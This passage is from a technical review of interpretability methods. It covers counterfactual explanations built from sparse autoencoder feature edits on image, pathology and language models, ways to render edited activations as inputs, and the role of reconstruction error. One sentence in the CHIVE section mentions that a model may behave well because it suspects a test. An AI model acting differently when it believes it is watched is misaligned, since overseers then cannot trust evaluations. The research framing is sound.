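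DiDAE had a higher Gain than the other methods on all three tasks. FastDiME, a faster gradient method, had Gains of 66.3, 13.1 and 15.3, and was slightly quicker than DiDAE on Camelyon17. A method that moves every image along one direction per classifier was faster than DiDAE on all three tasks, but its Gains were only 0.0, 5.0 and 12.5.

On CelebA-Blond, SCE flipped the classifier's decision on 96.5% of images and DiDAE on 58.9%, counting only flips that a separately trained copy of the classifier also made. Bender and colleagues argue that many of SCE's flips come from masks and textures that fool both classifiers without changing the person's hair or sex. DiDAE misses flips for the same reason that no single edit works in the small example. The classifier relied on both hair and sex, so after an edit to one, the other still favoured the original class.

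### Ranking thousands of features

With an SAE of thousands of features, DiDAE can also search for the ones a classifier relies on. It first fits a lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero:

minimise (1/N) Σ_i (β · a_i + b − y_i)² + λ Σ_k |β_k|

Here y_i is the difference between the classifier's two class scores on image i, and a_i contains the projections of the image's activation onto the dictionary directions. Features with nonzero coefficients become candidates. DiDAE tests each candidate for latent flips on every image, renders the edits that pass, and ranks the features by verified flips. A flip is verified if the real classifier changed its decision and the feature moved as intended.

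Guo and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the first step. When several features are correlated, lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, so a feature that the classifier relies on may never become a candidate. Because the directions overlap, their projections can be correlated even if the feature values are not. The later steps protect against the opposite mistake of selecting a feature with a misleading coefficient, because each candidate still has to flip the real classifier.

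An experiment on fireboats and lifeboats shows how much difference the later steps make. Bender and colleagues used a public SAE with 6,144 features for CLIP. They limited the training data to fireboats with the SAE's water-jet feature active and lifeboats with it inactive, so that the classifier would learn to rely on the jet. DiDAE ranked the water jet first. Of its 444 latent flips, 109 also flipped the real classifier's decision after rendering, and 92 of those passed the check on the feature. A feature automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had 309 latent flips, the second-highest number, but only 4 verified ones. A search that stopped at the edited activation would have ranked it among the most important features.

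Retraining on the counterfactuals for the water jet and other misleading features raised average accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement came on images without a jet, as expected if the classifier had relied on it. However, the test was easy in one respect, because Bender and colleagues planted the cue with the same SAE feature that the search then had to find. This guaranteed that the dictionary contained a direction for the cue, but a real cue may not match any single feature.

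A classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs of freight cars and passenger cars is a better test of that. The feature most active on these pictures was "trains", which doesn't show how the classifier tells the two classes apart. DiDAE's ranking put a feature labelled "bin" first. Editing it changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came next, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

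The before-and-after images also showed that the label "tracks" actually referred to a central view down a receding track, often with no car in it, which the classifier called a freight car. Retraining on these counterfactuals raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6. The original classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks wrong, so there is little evidence that this cue causes mistakes on real photographs.

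On a task with crocodiles and lizards in different surroundings, DiDAE ranked pairs of features from the same public SAE. The top two pairs changed the animal, and the next three changed the background. Retraining gave a Gain of 16.3, compared with 10.7 for the best of four correction methods that use labels for the misleading cue. Together, these results and the ImageNet experiments are better evidence for searching an SAE than the speed figures from Square.

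In the ImageNet experiments, the classifier used activations from DINOv3, while the dictionary came from CLIP, a different image model. Like a StylEx coordinate, an edit verified to flip the decision therefore need not correspond to anything in the classifier's own activations.

The final check is also weaker than the word "verified" suggests, because it tests only whether the intended feature moved in the right direction and places no limit on changes to the other 6,143 features. Many of the edits to the tracks feature recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails, so something else in the new picture may have caused the flip. Bender and colleagues suspect that ImageNet photographs fall into many separate visual types and that crossing from one class to the other can force the decoder to jump between them, but they have not tested this explanation.

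## Turning an edited activation into an image or a text

Raising a "plural subject" feature on "The key to the cabinets" may change the next word, but it doesn't produce an altered sentence we can read. The edited activation is several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they represent a plural subject, a misspelled "key" or nothing. To inspect the edit, we need an image or a text that corresponds to it.

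There may be no input that produces the edited activation. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. One of the vision models discussed below turns it into 256 patches with 1,024 numbers each, or 262,144 in total. Real images can therefore reach only a small part of the activation space, and an arbitrary edit will almost always fall outside it. Text has the same problem, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while a feature value can be any number in a range.

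A near match might be good enough, but nobody knows how near it has to be. The edit may also conflict with the rest of the network, since other tokens may already encode that the subject is singular.

### Reading the edit from the model's output

One option is to leave the input unchanged and look at an output with more detail than a single word. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tried this on two image models with error-preserving edits. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a feature whose example images showed blue feathers. Turning that feature down changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

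Their second experiment used a segmentation head, which labels each part of a picture. They suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch, including those without sand. The labels on sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other areas kept their labels. Unlike a single class label, this output shows where the edit took effect.

The evidence consists mainly of selected examples and interactive demonstrations, so we don't know how often such edits work. Class labels also don't show whether an edited activation is realistic. A bird classifier outputs a species for any input, so "Clark's nutcracker" could mean that the activation now represents a grey bird or that it no longer represents any plumage.

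### What the edit changed and what the generator filled in

A generator G that turns activations into images gives a fuller view, but it also adds details of its own. Three comparisons help to separate these from the edit, where x is the original image, h its activation, h′ the edited activation and φ the encoder:

- G(h) with x shows what the generator changes when there is no edit.
- G(h′) with G(h) shows the effect of the edit, provided that any random noise in the generator is the same both times.
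- φ(G(h′)) with h′ shows whether the new image really has the activation it is supposed to depict.

Comparing the original photograph directly with G(h′) mixes the first two differences. Even the second comparison doesn't isolate the feature, because the edit adds a known multiple of one direction, while the generator has to draw a whole picture that fits the result. If most white-tailed birds in the generator's training data were in flight, strengthening a "white tail" feature might also spread the bird's wings.

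### RecSAEI: strengthening and weakening a patch feature

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) use rendered edits to find out what features mean. The images that activate a feature most strongly often leave its meaning ambiguous, because a feature for the presence of a pattern and a feature for its density can be active on the same patches of the same birds. Their method, RecSAEI, uses a decoder that rebuilds images from the patch activations of a frozen vision model, either DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. The SAE has 16,384 features and is applied to the patch activations just before the model's last layer.

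To edit feature k, RecSAEI multiplies its value at patch p by a factor γ and keeps the reconstruction error:

h′_p = h_p + (γ − 1) z_{p,k} d_k

A factor of 0 removes the feature and a factor of 4 quadruples it. The edited patches then pass through the last layer and the decoder. A factor of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, so the resulting image is the baseline G(h).

The method edits only the patches where the feature is most active. It ranks patches by feature value and keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the total, with a minimum of four. If the values were 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two patches would reach 80%, and the minimum would add the next two. This keeps faint activity in the background from altering the whole picture.

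Gu and colleagues tested whether the rendered images help predict feature values on new photographs. For each of 1,000 features, they chose five pairs of photographs that the vision model represents similarly overall but that differ sharply in the feature's value. The evaluator, the language model GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick the photograph with the higher value in each pair, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. It saw photographs with high values ("top examples"), sometimes together with photographs with low values ("low examples") or reconstructions with the feature weakened and strengthened.

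| Photographs and vision model | Top examples | Top and reconstructions | Top and low examples | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
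| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Low examples, which are ordinary photographs without the feature, helped more than reconstructions in every row, so they are the better choice if only one of the two can be used. Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph (with and without the feature) raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight rows.

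On ImageNet with DINOv3, reconstructions lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when added to top examples alone and by 0.7 points when added to both kinds. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarse, which makes the right photograph easier to identify without help. That could explain why reconstructions would help only a little, but not why they lowered accuracy. The DINOv3 dictionary for ImageNet also had a higher reconstruction error than those for birds and cars, so its directions may be less clean, though the experiment didn't test this.

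In a smaller test on 200 bird features, the evaluator had to rely on a one-sentence description written from the same evidence. Adding reconstructions to the top and low examples then barely changed accuracy, which went from 67.3% to 67.1%. When the evaluator saw the images themselves, adding reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The reconstructions apparently contained details that a short description leaves out. No people took part in these tests, and predicting a feature's value is a different task from predicting a classifier's decision.

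### Tracing an image-level feature to its patches

Many classifiers rely on the class token, an extra token that gathers information from all patches. RecSAEI's decoder can't render this token, so Gu and colleagues trace a class-token feature back to patch features and edit those instead. Let y be the value of the class-token feature and g_p its gradient with respect to patch p. The method has four steps:

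1. Keep the patches that account for 80% of the total gradient length.
2. Calculate how sensitive y is to each patch feature, q_{p,k} = g_p · d_k.
3. Rank the patch features by Σ_p |z_{p,k} q_{p,k}| and keep the top K.
4. Move each patch along Σ_k q_{p,k} d_k, summed over those K features, with the total length of the edit set by a chosen strength s.

The score in the third step resembles the gradient estimate used in attribution patching, with zero in place of the donor's value. It favours features that are influential and present in the image. In a diagnostic test without the factor z_{p,k}, 96% of the top 128 features were inactive in every selected patch.

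The zero baseline has a familiar drawback in that it can give a high rank to widely shared features, which do little to distinguish one bird from another. The same patch feature ranked first for all three class-token features that Gu and colleagues break down in detail. It is more active on the background than on the object, and seems to indicate that an object is present elsewhere in the image.

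They compared this method with moving the patches directly along the gradient, using edits of the same total length. The table shows how much the class-token feature changed inside the model, and how much it changed once they had rendered the image and encoded it again:

| Edit | Change inside the model | Change after rendering and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, s = 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
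| 256 patch features, s = 0.01 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Gradient, s = 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 256 patch features, s = 0.03 | 99.8 | 33.9 |

The stronger gradient edit had the largest effect inside the model, but the image made from it collapsed, and the feature ended up below its starting value. Edits along SAE directions kept more of their effect when turned into images, but still only a quarter to a third. A large response to an edited activation is therefore weak evidence that any image would produce the same response.

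Edits of single patch features did worse on the same check. After rendering and re-encoding, the SAE feature had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with 87.0% for class-token features. When a patch-feature edit failed, the edit may not have affected the decoder's output, or the edited activation may have had no matching image.

### SCALE: steering tissue towards a prototype

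Images of pathology slides are so large that a computer has to divide them into thousands of tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) explains models that classify whole slides, for example as normal or cancerous. These models encode each tile, give it an attention weight and classify the weighted average of the encodings. SCALE edits the tiles with the highest weights, renders them with a diffusion model and runs the classifier on the new tiles. This produces a counterfactual in the original sense of an altered input.

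The SAE learned 12,288 features from 141 million tiles covering 32 groups of cancer cases. To change a slide from normal to tumour, SCALE selects the feature whose attention-weighted average differs most between the two classes. Because this selection relies on correlation, it carries the risks that Guo and colleagues described, although running the classifier afterwards does test the effect of the edit.

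SCALE doesn't simply raise the selected feature. It takes the ten training tiles with the highest values of that feature and averages their complete SAE codes into a prototype p. It then moves a tile's code z towards the prototype and mixes the decoded result with the original activation:

z′ = (1 − s) z + s p

h′ = (1 − β) h + β (D z′ + b_dec)

Qin and colleagues say they used the whole code because a tissue's appearance may depend on a combination of features, and because raising a single feature often produced visible artefacts or unrelated changes. One would expect such artefacts and changes if a tile with strong tumour features and unchanged normal-tissue features resembles no real tissue.

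This solution makes the explanation less specific. The prototype works like a donor averaged over ten tiles, and it can change thousands of feature values at once. Anything else those tiles share, such as organ of origin or staining, becomes part of the edit. A flip then shows that tissue resembling the prototype changes the prediction, but not that the selected feature is responsible.

The default settings are s = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Writing e for the reconstruction error and substituting one formula into the other gives

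h′ = h + 0.09 D(p − z) − 0.1 e

The activation therefore moves only 9% of the way towards the prototype and loses a tenth of its reconstruction error. With such a small shift, much of the result depends on the diffusion model. The main comparisons vary which tiles SCALE edits and how it joins them, but regenerating the same tiles from their unedited activations would be a useful further control. Without it, one can't tell how much of a prediction shift comes from the generator.

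The share of tissue that SCALE had to edit varied widely across 134 slides:

| Intended change | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, growth pattern 4 to 5 | Above 0.9 after 1% of tiles |
| Colon, normal to tumour | Close to 1 after 6% |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | Close to 1 after 25% |
| Breast and lung, normal to tumour | About 0.9 after 25% |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | Close to 1 after 50% |
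| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | Above 0.5 only after 50%, about 0.7 after 100% |

A quick response makes sense for detecting tumours, since one small tumour is enough to make a slide cancerous. The last two rows concern human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes some head and neck cancers. Even after SCALE had edited every tile, the model gave HPV-positive status a probability of only about 0.7. The prototype may lack something the classifier relies on, or the generator may not draw it. We can't tell which from the classifier's response alone.

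Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases without knowing which method had produced each image. Two of them judged each case, giving 60 assessments. They compared SCALE's image with two alternatives, one made by raising a single feature and the other by generating neighbouring areas independently. In 55 assessments (91.7%), the pathologist rated SCALE's image as more plausible than both alternatives. In 58 (96.7%), the pathologist found the edited image more consistent with the target class than the original was.

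The first result depends on the images used for comparison, because generating areas independently left visible seams between them. An image could be more plausible than two flawed ones and still not pass for real tissue. The second result is good evidence that SCALE generates the intended kind of tissue. But the pathologists compared each edited image with an original from the opposite class, so they could choose correctly even if much else had changed. They also didn't try to predict how the classifier would respond to new slides, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

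### From an edited activation to a text

Text that a language model writes under a clamp, such as Claude's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, shows the effect of the clamp but not what prompt would have had the same effect. Minimally editing the original prompt is a way to look for one. The edit should change the selected feature by the same amount as the clamp, keep other features as close as possible to their original values, and change as few words as possible. For a "plural subject" feature, the obvious candidate is "The keys to the cabinets", although the new word will change other features too.

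Researchers began editing representations partly because altered texts were hard to produce. *CausaLM* (2020) gives this reason, and assumes that comparing a text's original and edited representations approximates comparing the text with a properly altered version. Language models can now write the altered version, so researchers can test this assumption.

In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) convert edited representations back into text. They encode a short biography as one vector, apply a transformation that changes the person's gender, and pass the result to an inverter. The inverter generates a candidate text, encodes it, compares its vector with the edited one, and revises the text repeatedly. In one version of the edit, annotators judged 82% of originally female biographies to be about men, compared with 3% before the edit.

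The inverter introduces changes that don't come from the edit, especially to numbers and places. In one example, a male lawyer became "Ms.", the date of his award changed from 2017–2018 to 2016, and family law appeared among his areas of work. The inverter probably changed the date, but family law could come from either the inverter or an association between gender and profession in the representation.

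To separate these causes, Avitan and colleagues also inverted the unedited vectors and used the results as a baseline when counting which words had become more common. Inversion alone loses a fair amount of information. A profession classifier was 86.4% accurate when trained on the original biographies and 81.5% accurate when trained on the reconstructions from unedited vectors.

Their edits shifted whole classes of vectors and did not use an SAE. Applying the idea to a clamped feature would require an inverter for the language model's own activations, which form a sequence of vectors rather than a single summary vector. Encoding the recovered prompt with the SAE could then show whether the feature had changed as intended.

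Even comparing outputs is difficult, because language models choose words partly at random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, deal with this by reusing the same random numbers before and after an edit. The model picks the next token according to

next token = the w with the largest value of logit(w) + noise(w)

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each word's logit and choosing the word with the highest total gives exactly the model's usual probabilities. For example, suppose "is" has a logit of 1.0 and noise of 0.3, while "are" has a logit of 0.2 and noise of 0.5. The totals are 1.3 and 0.7, so the model writes "is". If the noise stays the same, an edit that raises the logit of "are" to 0.6 brings its total to 1.1, and the model still writes "is". Raising the logit to 0.9 brings the total to 1.4, and the model writes "are". If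 the noise were redrawn, the word could change even without an edit.

For an existing text, the method draws noise values consistent with the words the model chose, then reuses them to generate the text again with the edited model. The new text depends partly on the choice of noise, because other sampling procedures can give the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to measure the side effects of several interventions, none of which used an SAE. The most precise were edits to a model's weights that made it place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. These edits still changed the text generated from unrelated Wikipedia prompts by 10–15%, measured by edit distance. On prompts about the Louvre, they also changed details such as the museum's founder and founding date. Some of this drift occurs because one new word alters the context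 for every later word. The first word that differs when a feature is clamped is therefore better evidence of the feature's effect than the text that follows.

### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edit prompts rather than activations. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of many prompts and has a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

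In one case, Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. The function adds its second argument to a random number below its first, so the names are misleading. Renaming the arguments a and b reduced the errors to 1 in 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These results support the explanation that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

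Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A predictor reads the original exchange and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had considered each one worth testing.

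Predictors that could also look up the strongest SAE features at chosen tokens, with a description of each, did no better than those that had only read the exchange. Two other tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, didn't help either. The outputs sometimes contained useful clues, but other times were misleading or missed the relevant fact. They usually described both the prompt's content and the behaviour without indicating that one caused the other.

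This result is evidence against explaining behaviour by listing active features, but not against clamping or patching. Karvonen and colleagues excluded both interventions because a predictor that could intervene would be approximating the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the same work, recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.

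A matching test for a feature edit would have to check whether the edit predicts the effect of real changes to the prompt. In the randomNum case, suppose an SAE had a feature labelled "limits of a range" and setting it to zero removed the error. The test would then need the following:

1. Researchers fix the feature, its new value and the predicted change in behaviour before they see the results of any prompt edits.
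2. Several prompt edits change the concept in different words. The feature should stay active for "upper" and "lower" and become inactive for "a" and "b" or "multiplier" and "offset".
3. Control edits change the code's appearance but keep the names that suggest a range. Neither the feature nor the error rate should change much.
4. The unmodified model answers each prompt often enough to measure the error rate. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 13 points, so small effects would need many more.
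5. Predictions based on the feature edit have to beat those of someone who has read only the prompt and response, as well as predictions based on edits of the same size to unrelated features.

The fifth condition matters because a reader might guess, without any access to the model, that "max" and "min" are misleading. The test also requires someone to write a suitable prompt edit. The post about CHIVE argues that interpretability is most useful where such edits are hard to write. For instance, a model may behave well because it suspects a test, and it is difficult to construct a convincing scenario that doesn't raise that suspicion. Success on ordinary prompts would then be indirect evidence that feature edits can be trusted there.

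The prompt edit and the feature edit can also give different results. If zeroing the feature removes the error but renaming the parameters leaves the feature active, the feature's label is probably wrong. If renaming the parameters removes the error but no feature edit does, the model may be using information that the edited features don't carry, perhaps because that information is in the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

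## What the dictionary leaves out

Any edit to an SAE's features must either drop or keep the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, and either choice can give misleading results. Dropping e changes the activation the model runs on even before anyone edits a feature. Keeping e leaves part of the original input in an activation that should represent a different input.

In the small example, dropping the error produced a false flip, because setting z1 to 0 then gave a score of −0.2 instead of 0.3. We can detect the problem by running the model on ĥ with no feature edited, but only if we compare scores, because the score falls from 2.3 to 1.8 and the answer is still "yes".

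To see how keeping the error can mislead, suppose we copy features from a donor with z1 = 0, z2 = 1 and an error of (0, 0, −0.5):

| Activation passed to the rest of the model | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | yes |
| Original's reconstruction, nothing edited | 1.8 | yes |
| Donor's features, error dropped | −0.2 | no |
| Donor's features, original's error | 0.3 | yes |
| Original's features, donor's error | 1.3 | yes |
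| Donor's features and donor's error | −0.7 | no |

The donor's answer is "no", but copying all of its features leaves the answer at "yes", because the original's error still adds 0.5. A search over feature values could change the answer to "no" by also raising z2 above 2.5. But z2 is the same in both inputs, so the search would be using feature 2 to offset an error it can't edit. A real dictionary has enough directions to cancel almost any error in this way, and the resulting explanation would include features that have nothing to do with the difference between the inputs.

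Many researchers keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error when they edit features. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), which edits features involved in reasoning, keeps it to avoid degrading the model's performance. That is a good reason when the aim is to control a model, but an explanation also depends on what the error contains.

### Is the error just noise?

It wouldn't matter much which option we chose if the SAE's reconstruction error were unrelated to the input and had little effect on the output. In 2024, Gurnee tested the effect on the output in GPT-2 small by replacing residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee concluded that SAE errors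 are systematic and called them pathological.

The result depended on the choice of random points. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites follow-up work in which the gap disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. A uniformly random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction a later layer uses, so an error in that direction has unusually little effect.

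*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) scaled SAE errors to different lengths and found that those of ordinary SAEs had about the same effect as random errors that match the spread of real activations. In contrast, the errors of SAEs trained end to end, which learn to preserve the model's output, had little effect at short lengths, but the effect rose sharply from a length of about 50.

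*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's output changed most sharply. This happened after an average of 41.1 steps when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was a reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random. The model therefore responds to a reconstruction mostly as it does to a real activation.

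These results suggest that an ordinary SAE's error does no more damage than a realistic change of the same size. The error is still related to the input, however. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from each activation to its error and could predict about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Linear predictions also explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

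The part of the error that a linear map can't predict may be harder to remove. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew with the number of active features held fixed. A better method for choosing feature values reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left this part almost unchanged. The linearly predictable and unpredictable parts both affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

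The loss that Ma and colleagues derived for properties spread over many directions also affects TopK SAEs. When k is fixed, the share of such a property that the SAE recovers shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. Properties that take many features to describe are therefore the most likely to be missing from an explanation.

More recent experiments have found that the size of the error is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for several sets of activations. Replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, without editing any feature, increased the share of correct tool calls in all 48 variants tested. The correlation between the reconstruction loss and the size of the gain was only 0.08. Anyone who edited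 a feature in this model and dropped the error could easily credit the feature with an improvement that came from the reconstruction.

*ReSAE* (2026) found a similar mismatch when reconstructions replaced activations at several layers at once. Its SAEs, trained only on the part of each activation that a linear prediction misses, explained less variance than standard ones but preserved the model's predictions better. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and measured how well the effects of single features predict the effect of editing several together. On subject-verb agreement, reconstruction error correlated only weakly (−0.11) with how often the predicted direction was wrong. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a combined edit will have the effect predicted from its individual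 features.

### Error nodes in feature circuits

Marks and colleagues call the error units in their feature circuits error nodes, and there is one for each SAE and token. To measure a node's indirect effect, one gives only the error its donor value:

h′ = h + e(donor) − e(original)

If an error node has a large effect, some of what distinguishes the two inputs reaches the output without passing through any feature at that point. A circuit that includes the node may reproduce the model's behaviour well, but the node has no label and no parts that a person could interpret. In the Pythia-70M SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, errors made up 1–15% of the variance in activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which applies the same method, reports unexplained variance of 6% at layer 0 but 53% at layer 22 on its task prompts.

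Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and suggested using this share as a measure of SAE quality. Removing a few of a circuit's features destroyed performance even when all the error nodes stayed in place, so the error nodes alone were not enough for the model to choose the right verb.

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, looked more closely at the error nodes for sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where Gemma-2-2B has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". When they replaced the residual stream errors at the last token with their means in all but the final two layers, faithfulness, the share of the model's preference that survives, fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, which raised faithfulness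 to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring the "plural subject" feature alone was not enough to do this.

Much of the information in the earlier errors therefore seems to reach the output through features that a later SAE captures. So editing the available features at an earlier layer might leave the verb unchanged, because the relevant information is still in the error, while an edit at layer 18 or 19 might succeed.

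What the errors contain is less clear. Kutsyk and colleagues suspect that they hold intermediate steps in the computation of later features, but they could also hold ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. Copying only the donor's errors made the other verb more likely, as one would expect if the errors carried information about the subject. This result is hard to explain if removing the errors matters only because it gives later layers abnormal inputs, a possibility one reader raised.

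These results are preliminary, and the faithfulness scores depend heavily on which sentences are tested. When Kutsyk and colleagues kept only the sentences on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, the score of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the sentences they kept and failed almost completely on the others.

### How one direction can hide the error

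The usual measure of reconstruction quality, the percentage of variance explained, can also hide a large error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. Early layers produce them, and they make later layers attend to those tokens. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few such tokens can dominate it. In the middle layers of the ten language models tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

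An SAE can therefore score very well by reconstructing PC1 and doing much worse on everything else. If w is PC1's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

missing share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × missing share outside PC1

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for all other directions. The SAE missed 33% of that remainder, but this is only 0.037% of the total, so by the standard measure, the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance.

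The last two columns below give the share of the 50 most important features that recur after retraining the SAE from a different random start. The final column includes a correction described later.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Missing overall | Missing outside PC1 | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
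| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 96.0% |

By the standard measure, Gemma-2-2B has the worst SAE of the five and Qwen the best. Outside PC1, Qwen's is the worst.

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content", a label that fits some models better than others. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each token's PC1 value with the mean for its position in the text barely changed the model's prediction loss, so PC1 seems to carry little information about the particular text. In Qwen, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so PC1 may carry information more specific to the text in that model.

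### Important features that don't recur

Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the model's prediction loss increased. They counted a feature as matched if the second SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. SAEs normally differ somewhat between training runs, but one would expect the most important features to be the most stable.

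The explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 from many different combinations of features. Suppose an activation has a component of 600 along PC1 and nothing in a second, perpendicular direction. One feature pointing along PC1 could represent it with a value of 600. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could do so equally well if each has a value of 500:

500 · (0.6, 0.8) + 500 · (0.6, −0.8) = (600, 0)

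The two features' components outside PC1 cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves (300, −400), so the model receives a large component in the second direction that was absent from the original activation. Another training run could use a different second direction, in which case neither of its features would match these.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Tiles made up about 1% of the active dictionary in each model, but their share of the total importance was 2 to 66 times as large. Delisle and Tan tested whether the broken cancellation causes the damage by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the most affected models, this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

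An ablation that changes a decision in this way is evidence about the SAE's reconstruction, not about a concept the model used. Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't help, because the edit still subtracts the same vector. Ranking features by gradients or replacing them with their means didn't solve the problem either, since the top features still rarely recurred in most of the affected models.

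A TopK SAE's loss doesn't discourage tiles, because it limits the number of active features but not their values. In the example above, the two tiles' values total 1,000, while the single feature's value is only 600. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on this total raised the share of top features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of feature values avoided the problem in every model tested.

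### Two repairs

One of the two corrections Delisle and Tan propose is a bypass. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The features then don't have to rebuild PC1, and the model still receives it. In the affected models, the share of top features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, the bypass also reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9%, and using the reconstruction increased prediction loss by 44% less than before. In the other models, that error fell by less than 5%.

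The post-hoc repair doesn't require retraining. It excludes from the importance ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features, and the 50 most important remaining features recur almost as often as the top 50 do with the bypass. The repair leaves the dictionary unchanged, so it doesn't reduce reconstruction error. Even with the bypass, the SAEs missed 11% to 28% of the variance outside PC1.

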